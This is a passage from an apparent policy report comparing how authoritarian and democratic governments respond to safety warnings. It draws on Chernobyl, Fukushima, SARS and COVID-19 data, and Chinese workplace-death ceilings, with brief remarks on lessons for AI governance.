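Dyatlov replied in Nuclear Engineering International that INSAG-7 was still unfair to the staff. He said that he had chosen 700 megawatts for the test himself, for reasons unrelated to safety, and that the regulations allowed 200. According to him, the operators pressed the shutdown button calmly because their work was finished. He admitted that they had overlooked a fall in the margin from 15 rods to eight, but calculated that this added only 0.14 percentage points to a void effect of 2.5% to 3%. He also objected that some of the Soviet experts advising the IAEA had ignored the earlier warnings themselves. One was Yuri Cherkashov, who had signed the 1984 letter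 about the rods.

Dyatlov had an interest in blaming the designers, but the Shteynberg commission supports him on several points. The control room had no instrument that showed the margin. A computer about 50 metres from the control desk took 10 to 15 minutes to calculate it, and the manual treated the margin as a guide to spreading power evenly through the core. Dyatlov's calculation is less convincing because it covers only the void effect, and a low margin also left the rods in the position from which they would do most harm. INSAG-7's criticism of the improvised test also stands, since the crew did not need to know about a hidden fault to stop when the plan had failed. But both accounts agree that the designers knew about the faults and did not explain them to the operators.

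### TEPCO's tsunami estimate

The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) built the four reactors at the centre of the Fukushima accident on ground 10 metres above sea level. In July 2002 a government earthquake committee estimated a 20% chance that a major tsunami-producing earthquake would occur within 30 years somewhere along the Japan Trench, including the stretch off Fukushima. In 2006 the regulator told power companies to reassess their plants. A TEPCO affiliate applied the committee's assumptions to the site and reported in April 2008 that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres and flood the ground near Unit 4 about 2.6 metres deep. The emergency generators were in the buildings on that ground.

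According to the Supreme Court of Japan's *Judgments of the Supreme Court* (2022), TEPCO studied possible defences, then decided not to build any for the time being and commissioned more research from the Japan Society of Civil Engineers. Managers made that decision on 31 July 2008, and Makoto Takao, who had worked on tsunami protection at the company, testified about it at a criminal trial in 2018. TEPCO did not give the regulator its 15.7-metre figure until 7 March 2011.

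Four days later, the largest earthquake ever recorded in Japan caused a tsunami that flooded the site up to 5.5 metres deep. The water disabled the generators and most of the batteries, and three reactors melted down because nobody could cool them. The evacuation displaced as many as 160,000 people, according to the International House of Japan (2026).

Another Japanese company, Tohoku Electric, did heed a warning of this kind. Its Onagawa plant was closer to the earthquake than Fukushima Daiichi and was hit by a tsunami of about 13 metres. It came through safely largely because Yanosuke Hirai, an engineer who remembered accounts of ancient tsunamis, had insisted decades earlier on building it almost 15 metres above the sea. Both plants operated under the same government and regulator, so the form of government alone cannot explain what TEPCO did.

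### What the inquiry and the courts decided

Japan's parliament set up its own commission of inquiry, with legal power to demand documents. *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (National Diet of Japan, 2012) called the accident "manmade" and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO. The company and the regulators had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all electricity. But the main regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), told power companies that they did not need to plan for a total blackout, and then asked them to write the justification for not doing so.

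Nuclear Engineering International's *a manmade accident* reported the commission's conclusion that the relationship amounted to "regulatory capture", in which a regulator serves the industry it is supposed to supervise. NISA belonged to the economy ministry, which promoted nuclear power. In a separate ten-year review, the Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident (2026) recalled another weakness of the system, that power companies could excuse themselves by saying they had met the government's standards.

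The parliamentary commission's chairman, Kiyoshi Kurokawa, also blamed Japanese culture, including its "reflexive obedience" and reluctance to question authority. That explanation is hard to test, and Chernobyl counts against it because Soviet officials behaved in much the same way in a very different culture. In both countries, the regulator was part of the organisation that wanted the reactors built.

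Japan's courts have judged the government and TEPCO's managers less harshly than the commission did. In June 2022 the Supreme Court ruled, with one judge dissenting, that the state did not have to compensate evacuees. It found that a sea wall designed for the 2008 estimate would not have stopped the 2011 tsunami, which was much larger and came from a direction the estimate had treated as safe. The court added that the regulator would probably have ordered nothing more than a sea wall, because that was the accepted defence at the time.

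Later judgments have followed that one. On 2 September 2026 a court in Osaka rejected a claim against the state by 221 evacuees and ordered TEPCO to pay some of them about 90 million yen. The evacuees had asked for 2.9 billion. Zhang (张, 2026) counts dozens of similar lawsuits with more than 12,000 plaintiffs in *日本一法院判决东电赔偿福岛核事故避难者*, a report for China's Xinhua news agency.

TEPCO's former executives also escaped liability. Prosecutors declined to charge them, but a panel of citizens forced a trial. The case ended in March 2025, when the Supreme Court made the acquittal of two former executives final, according to RTHK's *US$92b Fukushima damages order overturned* (2025). Shareholders had won a separate case in 2022, when the Tokyo District Court ordered four executives to pay the company 13.3 trillion yen. That court considered the 2002 earthquake assessment scientifically reliable, Nuclear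 Engineering International reported. The Tokyo High Court cancelled the award in June 2025 because it found that the executives could not have foreseen the danger, according to the judgment published by the Courts of Japan. The shareholders' lawyer, Hiroyuki Kawai, told AFP that the ruling would make nuclear operators "even more complacent", in a report carried by TerraDaily.

The rulings show a difference between the two accidents. The Soviet warnings described a measured fault in the reactor, and correcting it would very probably have prevented the explosion. The Japanese warning was an estimate of a possible tsunami, and it turned out to be too low. TEPCO could still have put its generators on higher ground or made the buildings watertight, but it is less certain that acting on the 2008 estimate would have saved the plant. The Soviet case is the clearer example of recklessness as defined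 here, which depends on known risks and expert advice.

### Secrecy, regulators and the emergency response

Neither country had an independent regulator. Until 1984 the Soviet nuclear safety committee was a division of the ministry responsible for the reactor's design, and it approved the RBMK although the design broke many Soviet safety rules. Japan's regulator, NISA, was part of the economy ministry and only slightly more independent. Japan had courts, opposition parties and a free press, but before 2011 these did little to make the regulator stricter.

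The difference in secrecy was much larger. TEPCO withheld an estimate from its regulator, and the commission found that Japanese companies routinely covered up small accidents. In the Soviet Union, secrecy was state policy. According to the plant's history, Soviet nuclear leaders announced after the 1979 American accident at Three Mile Island that such an accident was impossible under socialism. Even the engineers who ran RBMKs could not find out what had happened at other RBMKs. In July 1986 the KGB compiled a list of facts about Chernobyl that were to stay classified, and in August it ordered its officers to do more to report problems at nuclear plants.

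Soviet authorities waited about 36 hours before evacuating Pripyat. They announced the accident only on the evening of 28 April, after instruments in Sweden had detected the radiation. They let the May Day parade in Kyiv go ahead, and in early May the KGB tried to stop foreign journalists from gathering information. At Fukushima, Japan ordered its first evacuation within hours and had extended the zone to 20 kilometres by the next evening.

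Japan's response had serious faults too. The government did not promptly publish its forecasts of where radiation would spread, and some families fled into its path. TEPCO avoided the word "meltdown" for two months. Only about a fifth of people in the towns around the plant knew of the accident when the first evacuation order came, according to the commission's survey. But the public could watch the explosions on television, so no official could have hidden the accident for two days.

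The two countries differed most in their inquiries. Japan's parliamentary commission interviewed 1,167 people and broadcast all but the first of its 19 meetings. Within 16 months of the accident, it published conclusions that were damning for the government. The Soviet government knew the main technical causes within weeks and concealed them. The Shteynberg commission gave an honest account only in 1991, when political controls had loosened and the Soviet Union was close to collapse.

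Once the Soviet government accepted that the reactors were dangerous, it repaired them quickly, announcing the main changes less than six weeks after the accident. Engineers then added absorbers to reduce the void effect and redesigned the rods. They cut the rods' insertion time from 18 seconds to 12 and later installed a separate system that acted in under 2.5 seconds. Most of these ideas had been available for years. An authoritarian government could evidently order repairs across a whole industry without publicly admitting why they were needed.

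Japan's institutional reforms went further. In 2012 Japan abolished NISA, created a more independent regulator and required every reactor to pass stricter safety standards before restarting. Misconduct by the companies continued. In September 2026 the president and the chairperson of Chubu Electric, Japan's third-largest utility, resigned because the company had manipulated earthquake safety data on two reactors for years, according to Japan Today's *Chubu Electric Power execs resign over falsified quake safety data* (2026). The company also withdrew its applications to restart the reactors.

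### China's pause after Fukushima

China had the largest reactor-building programme in the world in 2011. That January, the research office of the State Council, China's cabinet, warned that the programme was expanding too fast and that the safety regulator had too few staff. On 16 March, five days after the tsunami, the State Council stopped approving new nuclear plants and ordered safety inspections of every reactor in operation or under construction. It lifted the suspension in October 2012, but it set stricter standards, allowed no new plants inland and approved few projects before 2015.

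The pause is a good example of authoritarian caution, because Premier Wen Jiabao's government slowed an industry that it owned and wanted to expand. The government also had a political motive, since fear of radiation had set off panic buying of salt in Chinese cities. But work continued on more than 20 already approved reactors, so the government gave up less than it would have with a complete halt.

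Democracies reacted differently to Fukushima. Germany shut its oldest reactors within days and later closed the rest. In February 2012 the American regulator licensed two new reactors in Georgia, although its chairman voted against the licenses because he wanted a binding commitment to apply the lessons of the accident. In this case China was more cautious than the United States but less cautious than Germany.

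Soviet leaders dismissed a foreign accident as something that could only happen under capitalism, while China's leaders treated one as a reason to check their own plants. That warning was fairly easy to accept, because the accident was widely televised and no Chinese official was to blame. China's response is therefore weak evidence of how it would treat a secret report from one of its own engineers.

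### Who learned of the warnings

Fukushima shows that a democracy can fail to act on a serious warning for years when its regulator is close to the industry. Elections and a free press do not replace an independent inspector, and before the disasters the public in both Japan and the Soviet Union knew almost nothing of the specific dangers. Two accidents are too few to show which kind of government ignores advisers more often.

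The clearest difference before the accidents was what the people running the plants knew. Masao Yoshida, who managed Fukushima Daiichi during the accident, had headed the TEPCO department that handled the 2008 estimate. At Chernobyl, the letter about the rods went to the director, but the operators didn't know that the shutdown button could increase the reactor's power until they pressed it. Japanese operators were also badly prepared, since they had no usable manual for a total blackout, but nobody had hidden a fault in the reactor from them.

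The two cases differed even more after the accidents. Japanese citizens learned of the 15.7-metre estimate within a year and could sue the company and the state over it, though they mostly lost. Soviet citizens believed for years that careless operators were to blame. Foreign engineers had to work out the rod effect for themselves, and Soviet experts first acknowledged it in 1987. Any country with a reactor could learn from Fukushima almost at once, as China did.

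Openness therefore helped more after the first disaster than before it. For AI, this means openness is most valuable when failures are small enough to learn from, and less valuable when nobody can undo the harm.

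## SARS and COVID-19: suppressed warnings and death rates

Chinese officials hid the early stages of the SARS epidemic in 2002 and 2003, and the government then built a national reporting system to prevent another cover-up. In December 2019, the related virus that causes COVID-19 appeared in Wuhan. The two outbreaks are a good test of whether an authoritarian government can learn to hear warnings, because the second came after the government had admitted the problem and spent heavily on fixing it.

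### The SARS cover-up

Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), a pneumonia caused by a coronavirus, appeared in Guangdong province in November 2002. Experts wrote a report on it in January, but officials classified it as top secret, and nobody with the authority to open it was available for three days. SARS eventually infected more than 5,300 people in China and killed 349, according to the Institute of Medicine's *Learning from SARS* (2004).

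Central officials hid the disease too. On 3 April 2003 the health minister, Zhang Wenkang, told reporters that Beijing had 12 cases. Six days later his deputy, Ma Xiaowei, raised the figure to 22 and said, "Today, the numbers I report are correct." The same day Jiang Yanyong, a retired senior doctor at the army's leading hospital, said he knew of at least 120 cases in three military hospitals, according to a Hoover Institution account. Jiang had written to Chinese state television, which ignored him, and the American magazine Time published his figures. On 20 April the government raised Beijing's total to 339 and dismissed both Zhang and the city's mayor. It then quarantined thousands of people, and the outbreak was over by July.

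### The reporting system built after SARS

The new reporting system, which began operating in 2004, let hospitals enter a patient's details into a computer and alert health authorities in Beijing without waiting for city and provincial authorities to pass the news up. Officials described the system as immune from meddling, according to a New York Times report reposted by Energy Bulletin. In a 2013 speech, the head of the national health ministry said that 98% of medical institutions at county level or above were connected, and that the average reporting time had fallen from five days to four hours. The Regulatory Review's *The Delayed Response in Wuhan Reveals Legal Holes* (2020) quotes the speech.

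Chinese officials also rehearsed for outbreaks. The political scientist Dali Yang (2026) describes a national exercise in July 2019 that simulated an infection arriving from abroad, and others in Hubei province before Wuhan, its capital, hosted the World Military Games. The NZ Herald reported that more than 8,200 officials took part in one online drill, tracing the contacts of an imaginary traveller with a fever. George Gao, who ran China's Center for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), said in 2019 that he was very confident there would be no other "SARS incident", according to Genetic Literacy Project's *Why China's 'crack' disease control agency failed to contain COVID* (2020). The article adds that the COVID-19 virus was rampant in Wuhan by the time Gao heard of it.

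### Wuhan, December 2019 to 20 January 2020

Doctors and laboratories noticed the new disease quickly. On 27 December Zhang Jixian, a respiratory doctor at a provincial hospital in Wuhan, reported an unusual pneumonia in an elderly couple and their son. At about the same time Vision Medicals, a commercial laboratory in Guangzhou, found a new coronavirus in a sample from another Wuhan patient and told the patient's hospital. On 30 December Ai Fen, head of the emergency department at Wuhan Central Hospital, received a test result from a second laboratory, which had mistakenly identified the virus as SARS. She sent the result to a colleague. It reached Li Wenliang, an eye doctor at the hospital, who passed the warning to his former classmates.

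Local institutions silenced Ai and Li. Ai's hospital reprimanded her, and on 3 January the Wuhan police made Li sign a statement that he had spread falsehoods. He died of the disease in February. According to Hot Air's *Why did China's multimillion-dollar virus early warning system fail?* (2020), the hospital told doctors in a leaked document not to report any case without their supervisors' approval. Health workers could in principle report directly to the national CDC, as Huang points out, but hospitals deferred to local health officials, who withheld the cases. Gao learned of the outbreak on 30 December from messages circulating online, not from the reporting system.

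Local concealment cannot explain the next three weeks, because experts from Beijing reached Wuhan on 31 December. On 3 January the National Health Commission, which had replaced the health ministry, told laboratories not to publish anything about the virus without permission. Zhang Yongzhen, a virologist in Shanghai, sequenced the virus's genome on 5 January and warned the commission. He published the genome on 11 January, and the next day officials closed his laboratory for "rectification". The commission's head, Ma Xiaowei, had vouched for the false SARS figures in 2003. On 14 January he told provincial officials in a closed teleconference that the outbreak was the most severe challenge since SARS, according to internal documents that the Associated Press obtained. The public learned that the virus was spreading between people only on 20 January, when the SARS specialist Zhong Nanshan confirmed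 it on state television.

How much the visiting experts knew is disputed. Some later said that Wuhan officials had hidden infections among hospital staff from them, while Guo's South China Morning Post article *Coronavirus* raised the possibility that the experts themselves had hidden the truth. The law gave both sides an excuse because, as The Regulatory Review explains, it relied on national experts rather than local governments to judge and announce an outbreak. Wuhan's mayor said on television that he could not release information without authorisation.

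Local authorities therefore blocked warnings until about 30 December, and both local and central authorities blocked them after that. Reforms had made warnings faster to send, but the people who knew most still had reason to fear reporting it, as in the famine of 1959. China Books Review's *How Covid Wasn't Contained* (2024), an interview with Dali Yang, describes a network designed to overcome divisions between agencies, which is a different problem from fear.

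The government had still learned from SARS. It took about seven weeks from the first cases to admit how serious COVID-19 was, compared with about five months for SARS in 2003. It locked down Wuhan three days after Zhong's announcement. But the new virus spread much more easily than SARS, and by then it had reached other countries.

### Democracy and deaths in earlier epidemics

Two outbreaks in one country cannot show whether democracies generally have fewer epidemic deaths. *Democratic Regimes and Epidemic Deaths* (McMann and Tisch, 2021), a V-Dem working paper, used a database of 1,490 epidemics between 1900 and 2019 to compare the deaths in each with the country's score on V-Dem's liberal democracy index in the year before the epidemic began. The main model covered 1,221 epidemics and controlled for population, urbanisation and region. It predicted about 67 deaths per epidemic in a country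 scoring 0, the least democratic score, and 19 in a country scoring 1, the most democratic, which is roughly 70% fewer.

That figure compares the two ends of the scale. By the same model, a country that moved from 0.2 to 0.6 would have about 38% fewer deaths. The effect falls by about half when the model includes public health spending, although McMann and Tisch argue that higher spending may be one way democracy saves lives. The main model explains less than 8% of the variation in deaths. Cholera caused a third of the epidemics, most of the epidemics were in sub-Saharan Africa, and only 43 of those in the main model were in liberal democracies. The result is therefore a weak guide to how China and the United States would handle a new technology.

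McMann and Tisch also tested the parts of democracy separately. Fair elections and strong legislatures and courts were associated with fewer deaths, but freedom of expression had no clear effect. They suggest that people use free speech both to expose official failures and to spread misinformation. The result for free expression fits poorly with Drexel and Kelley's argument, which gives news coverage a central part in how democracies learn from disasters.

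### Reported deaths and excess mortality

COVID-19 at first seemed to reverse the pattern. Cassan and Van Steenvoort (2021), in *Political regime and COVID 19 death rate*, followed 137 countries through the first year of the pandemic and found that democracies reported 3.7 times as many deaths per person as autocracies. They considered three explanations: autocracies controlled the virus better, had younger populations and other relevant differences, or hid deaths.

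Differences in age, wealth, hospital beds and similar factors accounted for nearly all of the early gap. Adjusting for the strictness of lockdowns changed almost nothing, which counts against the idea that autocracies were better at controlling the virus. But after about 200 days, a gap opened that none of these factors explained. If manipulation of the figures caused it, autocracies had hidden about 400,000 deaths by the end of the first year, or 13% of the world total. Cassan and Van Steenvoort call this suggestive evidence rather than proof, since an unmeasured factor could also be responsible.

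Some early studies looked instead at the case fatality rate, the share of people with confirmed infections who died. *Is COVID-19 the end of US hegemony?* reports that most countries with a rate above 5% in late June 2020 were rated "free" by the American organisation Freedom House. But this rate depends heavily on testing, because a country that tests only its sickest patients will seem to have a deadlier epidemic. Yao, Li and colleagues (2021) state in the abstract of *Democracy and case fatality rate of COVID-19 at early stage of pandemic* that, among 47 rich countries, the more democratic ones had higher fatality rates. Their regression shows the opposite, with slightly lower rates in the more democratic countries, and they found no significant link across all 148 countries they studied. The study should not be used as evidence that democracy made the pandemic worse.

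Excess mortality is a better measure than reported deaths because it does not depend on what officials write on death certificates. Landman and Smallman-Raynor (2023), in *The politics of COVID-19*, compared the two measures in 155 countries for 2020 and 2021. All five of V-Dem's democracy indices were strongly associated with more reported deaths, but none was significantly associated with excess mortality. Landman and Smallman-Raynor conclude that democracies may only appear to have failed because they reported deaths more honestly.

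*Fighting the Disease or Manipulating the Data?* (Knutsen and Kolvani, 2022) shows how under-reporting can reverse the ranking of more and less democratic countries by death rate. It divides countries at the midpoint of V-Dem's electoral democracy index and compares each group's average official death rate up to September 2021 with its average in *The Economist*'s estimates of excess mortality.

| Deaths per 100,000 people | Reported | Estimated unreported | Total |
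|---|---|---|---|
| More democratic countries | 116 | 51 | 167 |
| More autocratic countries | 39 | 152 | 191 |

In a country of 10 million people, these averages would mean 11,600 reported deaths in a democracy and about a third as many, 3,900, in an autocracy. Adding the unreported deaths raises the totals to 16,700 in the democracy and 19,100 in the autocracy, so the autocracy would have about 14% more deaths.

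The totals are uncertain, partly because many countries do not publish complete death records. The Economist estimated excess deaths in those countries with a statistical model whose 121 inputs include democracy scores. Official tolls can also be too low without deliberate concealment. Peru, a democracy, more than doubled its official toll after it stopped requiring a positive test to count a death. Excess mortality also includes people who died because hospitals were full, and it falls when lockdowns prevent influenza.

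Neumayer and Plümper (2022), in *Does 'Data fudging' explain the autocratic advantage?*, tried to allow for such problems and separately analysed 93 countries with real death records. Among those countries, the monthly gap between excess and reported deaths was 12.7 per 100,000 people larger in the most autocratic than in the most democratic. Excess mortality was also lower in democracies, but this difference was only marginally statistically significant, and it was not significant when they added countries with estimated records. The evidence that autocracies under-report deaths is therefore much stronger than the evidence that more of their people died. Under-reporting can also distort accident figures.

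Knutsen and Kolvani found that democracies with capable governments had fewer excess deaths than equally capable autocracies. That comparison is closer to the case of the United States and China, though China was an exception for most of the pandemic.

### China's low death toll and sudden reopening

Between January 2020 and June 2022, China reported about one COVID-19 death per 100,000 people and the United States reported 306. Under-reporting cannot explain the difference. Knutsen and Kolvani cite estimates that the true number of deaths early in the outbreak was up to three times the official figure, but tripling China's rate for the whole period would still leave it at about a hundredth of the American rate. Once China's leadership accepted the danger, lockdowns, mass testing and closed borders kept the virus rare for nearly three years.

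Ending China's zero-COVID policy was also known to be dangerous. In May 2022, scientists at Fudan University in Shanghai and their colleagues published a model in Nature Medicine that estimated an uncontrolled Omicron wave could kill about 1.55 million people in China. They advised vaccinating more old people and stocking antiviral drugs. By late November, only about 40% of people over 80 had received a booster. After protests against the lockdowns spread through several cities, the government dropped most of its controls on 7 December without completing the vaccination campaign.

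The government reported about 60,000 COVID-19 deaths in hospitals over the next five weeks. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2023) used university obituaries and internet searches to estimate 1.87 million excess deaths among people aged 30 and over in December and January, with a range of 0.71 to 4.43 million. The central estimate is about 133 deaths per 100,000 people, less than half the rate the United States had reported by mid-2022. The upper estimate would be about equal to the US rate.

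The lockdowns probably saved many lives by delaying most infections until vaccines existed. But the reopening fits this report's definition of recklessness, because the government knew the risk and went ahead without safeguards that the country's own scientists had recommended. The warning was public and had appeared in a leading scientific journal.

### Democracies that overrode their health advisers

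Elected leaders also rejected advice. In April 2020 Brazil's president, Jair Bolsonaro, dismissed his health minister, Luiz Henrique Mandetta, who had supported social distancing. The next minister disagreed with Bolsonaro over an unproven drug and resigned within a month. In September 2020 Britain's scientific advisers recommended a short lockdown. Boris Johnson refused, then imposed a longer one on England in November. In the United States, President Trump played down the threat in public. By June 2022 these three countries had reported between 267 and 315 deaths per 100,000 people, compared with fewer than 30 in Japan, New Zealand and Taiwan, which are also democracies.

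Leadership style may matter more than whether a country holds elections. A study of 42 countries, cited in *Democratic quality and excess mortality during the COVID-19 pandemic*, found that excess mortality was eight percentage points higher under populist governments. The overruled advisers' views could still be made public, a protection that Li Wenliang lacked. Mandetta could criticise Bolsonaro openly. The British government published its advisers' recommendation three weeks after they made it, which let the opposition demand a lockdown while it could still help, though Johnson refused.

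The Chinese outbreaks therefore support the claim that authoritarian governments ignore safety advisers mainly in the case of early warnings. In both outbreaks, officials punished or silenced the people who first saw the problem, the second time despite a system built to prevent this. The evidence does not show that authoritarian governments are worse at managing a danger their leaders already recognise. China managed COVID-19 more strictly than almost any democracy until it lifted its restrictions without preparing. The AI equivalent of a doctor in Wuhan would be an engineer who sees a model fail a safety test before anyone outside the company knows.

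## Workplace deaths in China and accident rates across countries

Epidemics and reactor accidents are rare, so each one is weak evidence of how a government usually behaves. Workplace accidents happen every day, which makes them a better test of whether an authoritarian government can make a country safer once it decides to. In China, however, much of the data comes from officials whose careers depend on the figures.

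### The death ceilings of 2004

In the early 2000s China promoted provincial officials largely for economic growth. After a run of severe and well-publicised accidents, the State Council ordered national and local safety targets in January 2004. The next month the national safety regulator gave each province "death ceilings", the maximum numbers of accidental deaths it could report that year without harming its leaders' careers.

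Coal mining, railways, farming and other industries each had a ceiling on deaths, as did accidents that killed three or more people. Road accidents and fires also had ceilings, whether or not the victims were at work. The first-year aim was to cut deaths nationally by 2.5%. Provinces reported their deaths every quarter, and the People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, printed the figures. The regulator based each new ceiling closely on the previous year's reported deaths, so a province that reported far fewer deaths could expect a lower ceiling the next year.

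Reported deaths fell by about 45% between 2005 and 2012. In *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government*, Fisman and Wang (2017) collected the published figures and concluded that manipulation very likely accounted for a significant part of the fall.

### How a break in the figures reveals false reporting

In the American Economic Association's *Staying beneath the death ceiling* (2017), Raymond Fisman gives the example of a province that is allowed 1,300 workplace deaths. Its leaders suffer no harm if they report 1,300, but reporting one more could keep them from being promoted. No safety programme can control a difference of one death, which depends on luck, such as whether a scaffold collapses on 30 December or 2 January.

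Suppose 40 year-end totals, from various provinces and years, are within 2% of their ceilings. If officials report honestly, about 20 should be just below the ceiling and 20 just above. If 35 are below and only five above, officials have probably altered about 15 of them. Researchers can infer this without knowing the true number of deaths anywhere. They cannot tell how many deaths are missing, because an altered total might originally have been slightly or far above the ceiling.

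Fisman and Wang formally tested eight sets of figures this way and found a sharp break at the ceiling in all eight. The break was smallest for fires and for accidents with three or more deaths, which are harder to hide or reclassify. Totals for the first nine months of the year showed no comparable break, except in coal mining, so most of the adjusting seems to have happened in the last quarter.

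Officials had some room to adjust the count. A person hurt in a traffic accident counted as a road death only if he died within seven days, which gave officials a reason to keep victims alive past the seventh day. Provinces could also have stayed under some ceilings honestly, such as by closing mines in December. But measures like mine closures would not explain the break in the overall totals, because nearly 80% of the deaths counted were road deaths.

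Some provinces passed the pressure down to city officials through rules known as "no safety, no promotion". Guangdong adopted them first, in 2005, and 20 of China's 31 provinces had them by mid-2015. Fisman and Wang found that a province with these rules was about ten percentage points less likely to exceed a ceiling, compared with a usual risk of 19%. They describe this as a larger decline in deaths, but the evidence is weak because the result is significant only at the 10% level and the ratio of deaths to the ceiling did not change significantly. They add that the rules may have made it easier for city and provincial officials to collude, since both now wanted a low count.

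### Whether workplaces became safer

Liu (2023), in *Where Are the Missing Dead?*, used records of individual accidents to look for hidden deaths. Reported deaths fell by 33.8% after the ceilings took effect, but the whole decline came from sectors where rival officials could not observe one another's accidents. Traffic deaths, which happen in public, showed no clear change. One would expect this pattern if officials hid deaths wherever they could.

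Another possible explanation is that more than half of the 13,350 accidents in Liu's data, which cover 2000 to 2005, were in coal mines, where safety was improving for other reasons. During the 1990s about 6,000 Chinese miners died each year, or five for every million tonnes of coal, according to The Conversation. By 2013 the number had fallen to just over 1,000, or 0.3 per million tonnes. Wright (2021), in *The Political Economy of China's Dramatically Improved Coal Safety Record*, considers it almost impossible that the official figures hide a lack of remarkable improvement. Even if mines hid two out of three deaths in 2013 and none in the 1990s, the rate would have fallen by more than 80%.

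Wright attributes the improvement partly to the government, but also to economic development, changes in the labour market and the health of the coal industry. Concealment of accidents continued. In January 2013 the owners of a mine in Gansu province tried to hide a flood that had killed four workers. A whistleblower told the safety authorities, and the government punished 33 mining and government officials.

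India is a useful comparison because it was a democracy and, at the start of the 1990s, about as poor as China. Its mines killed about 0.5 people per million tonnes of coal in that decade, a tenth of the Chinese rate. Poverty alone cannot explain a gap that large. India's rate was lower partly because it dug a much larger share of its coal from open pits, which are safer than underground mines. By 2013 China's rate had fallen below India's 1990s rate, though China had not become more democratic.

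Competition for promotion may have influenced how hard officials tried to prevent deaths. In Shi and Xi's *Race to Safety*, coal mine deaths in a Chinese city rose and fell with those in other cities of the same province, but not with those in other provinces. City officials compete mainly with others in their province, so they may have aimed to do no worse than their rivals.

### Companies with political connections

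National averages can also hide companies that escape the rules. Fisman and Wang (2015), in *The Mortality Cost of Political Connections*, studied publicly traded Chinese companies in mining, chemicals, metals, construction and similar industries from 2008 to 2013. They called a company connected if one of its top executives had been a mayor or vice-mayor in its home city, or had held a post of at least that rank in provincial or central government. They found 1,332 deaths through company reports, government records and press searches.

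Connected companies had 0.084 deaths a year per 1,000 employees, compared with 0.024 at other companies. Some of the difference was because connected companies were larger and more often state-owned. After adjusting for such factors, Fisman and Wang found that connected companies still had two to three times the death rate of the others. Individual companies also had higher death rates when they employed a connected executive than when they did not.

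Hidden deaths are unlikely to explain the result, because connected companies would probably find it easier to hide deaths, which would make the gap look smaller than it is. Accidents with at least three deaths, which are harder to hide, were more than three times as common at connected companies.

The most likely explanation is that inspectors left connected companies alone. Companies did not have to disclose safety violations, so Fisman and Wang counted those reported in newspapers. They looked at companies that were connected in some years and not in others. In years without a death, the rate of reported major violations was zero when these companies had a connected executive and 4.6% when they did not. So few violations were reported that this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.11). In years with a death, the rate was about 16% in both cases, which suggests that connections stopped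 protecting a company once someone had died.

The effect of connections on death rates fell almost to zero in provinces with "no safety, no promotion" rules. In provinces that adopted the rules during the study, the death rate fell by 86% at connected companies and by 30% at the rest. Fisman and Wang treat this as suggestive because death rates were falling across the country and provinces did not adopt the rules at random. Some of the fall could also reflect better concealment, since the same rules may have distorted provincial figures. After the rules came in, connected companies received fewer pollution fines, perhaps because they used their influence to avoid environmental rules instead.

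Companies in democracies also use influence to weaken regulators, as TEPCO did in Japan. But in China the local safety boards answer to officials judged on growth, workers cannot form independent unions, and a local newspaper takes a risk by investigating a former mayor. An inspector who wants to resist a powerful company therefore has few allies outside the government.

### The promotion veto of 2018

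In 2018 the government made the penalty harsher by barring the responsible local officials from promotion after any accident with three or more deaths, however well they performed otherwise. Yi Chen and colleagues studied the change using daily records from 276 cities between 2015 and 2022. Stanford University's China centre, SCCEI, summarises their work in *How Zero-Tolerance Accountability Rules Can Produce “Lying Flat” Officials*.

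Before the 2018 change, officials tried to make up for an accident. New company registrations rose by about 9.7% in the following weeks, partly because officials approved weaker applications, and environmental penalties rose by about 2.8%. Both responses disappeared after 2018. Officials whose careers were already ruined had little reason to work harder, and giving up in this way is known in China as "lying flat".

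Accidents of this kind fell from 223 in 2017 to 39 in 2022. SCCEI credits the reform, but severe pandemic lockdowns also closed many workplaces in 2022. The veto also gave officials a much stronger reason to report two deaths when three people had died.

Official figures have continued to improve. China recorded more than 18,000 deaths in workplace accidents in 2025, 7% fewer than the year before (Jiang, *China reports drop in workplace accidents, fatalities in 2025*, 2026). Prosecutors charged 16,648 people with workplace safety offences between January 2023 and June 2026, and prosecutors said some companies still put production ahead of safety (China Daily, *China prosecutors chart work on workplace safety violations*, 2026).

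Targets like these would be hard to apply to advanced AI. A ceiling works only for harm that happens often enough to count, and a government cannot wait for several AI catastrophes before judging its officials, so it would have to rely on test results instead. Fisman warns that if officials can manipulate a count of dead bodies, they can probably manipulate less concrete measures more easily.

### Rail and air safety after the Wenzhou collision

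Drexel and Kelley cite the Wenzhou train collision as a disaster that led to scapegoating and weak reform. China's later transport record is some of the stronger evidence against their argument.

On 23 July 2011 lightning damaged signalling equipment near Wenzhou, in eastern China. The system wrongly showed that a section of track was clear, and a high-speed train ran into another on that section. Forty people died. Workers soon broke up and buried part of the wreckage at the site, which many people took for a cover-up. Censors tried to limit coverage, but millions of posts about the crash appeared on the social network Weibo. In December government investigators blamed serious flaws in the design of the signalling equipment and the railway ministry's failure to check it properly before use. They held 54 officials responsible, including Liu Zhijun, the former railway minister who had driven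 the rapid expansion of high-speed rail and had already lost his post over corruption.

The government lowered train speeds, suspended approval of new lines and inspected existing ones. In 2013 it abolished the railway ministry, which had both run the trains and supervised their safety. The high-speed network has since grown several times over, to more than 45,000 kilometres. The best-known fatal accident on it since then, a derailment in Guizhou in 2022, killed the driver but no passengers.

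Chinese airlines had no fatal passenger crash between August 2010 and March 2022, when a China Eastern Boeing 737 crashed in Guangxi and killed all 132 people on board. China's aviation regulator also grounded the Boeing 737 MAX before its American counterpart did. It acted in March 2019, the day after the model's second crash in five months. The United States waited two more days, although its regulator had estimated after the first crash that, without a fix, the fleet could suffer about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime. China was in a trade dispute with the United States at the time and had less to lose from embarrassing Boeing, but its decision was still the more cautious one.

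Spain, a democracy with a large high-speed network, also failed to act on a safety warning. In 2011 a railway manager warned in writing about a sharp bend near Santiago de Compostela, where drivers had to brake hard and no automatic system slowed the train. In 2013 a train took the bend at more than twice the speed limit, and about 80 people died.

China's passenger safety records are easier to trust than its mining statistics. An airliner has a passenger list, and international rules let the country that built it join the investigation. A train crash has hundreds of witnesses with phones. The government can more easily hide the cause of a crash than the crash itself. On the first two anniversaries of the China Eastern crash, investigators issued short statements that gave no cause. Outsiders are also less likely to learn about near misses, or about accidents to track workers far from any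 passengers. In November 2025 a test train in Yunnan killed 11 track workers, so a good passenger record does not mean the railway is equally safe for its staff.

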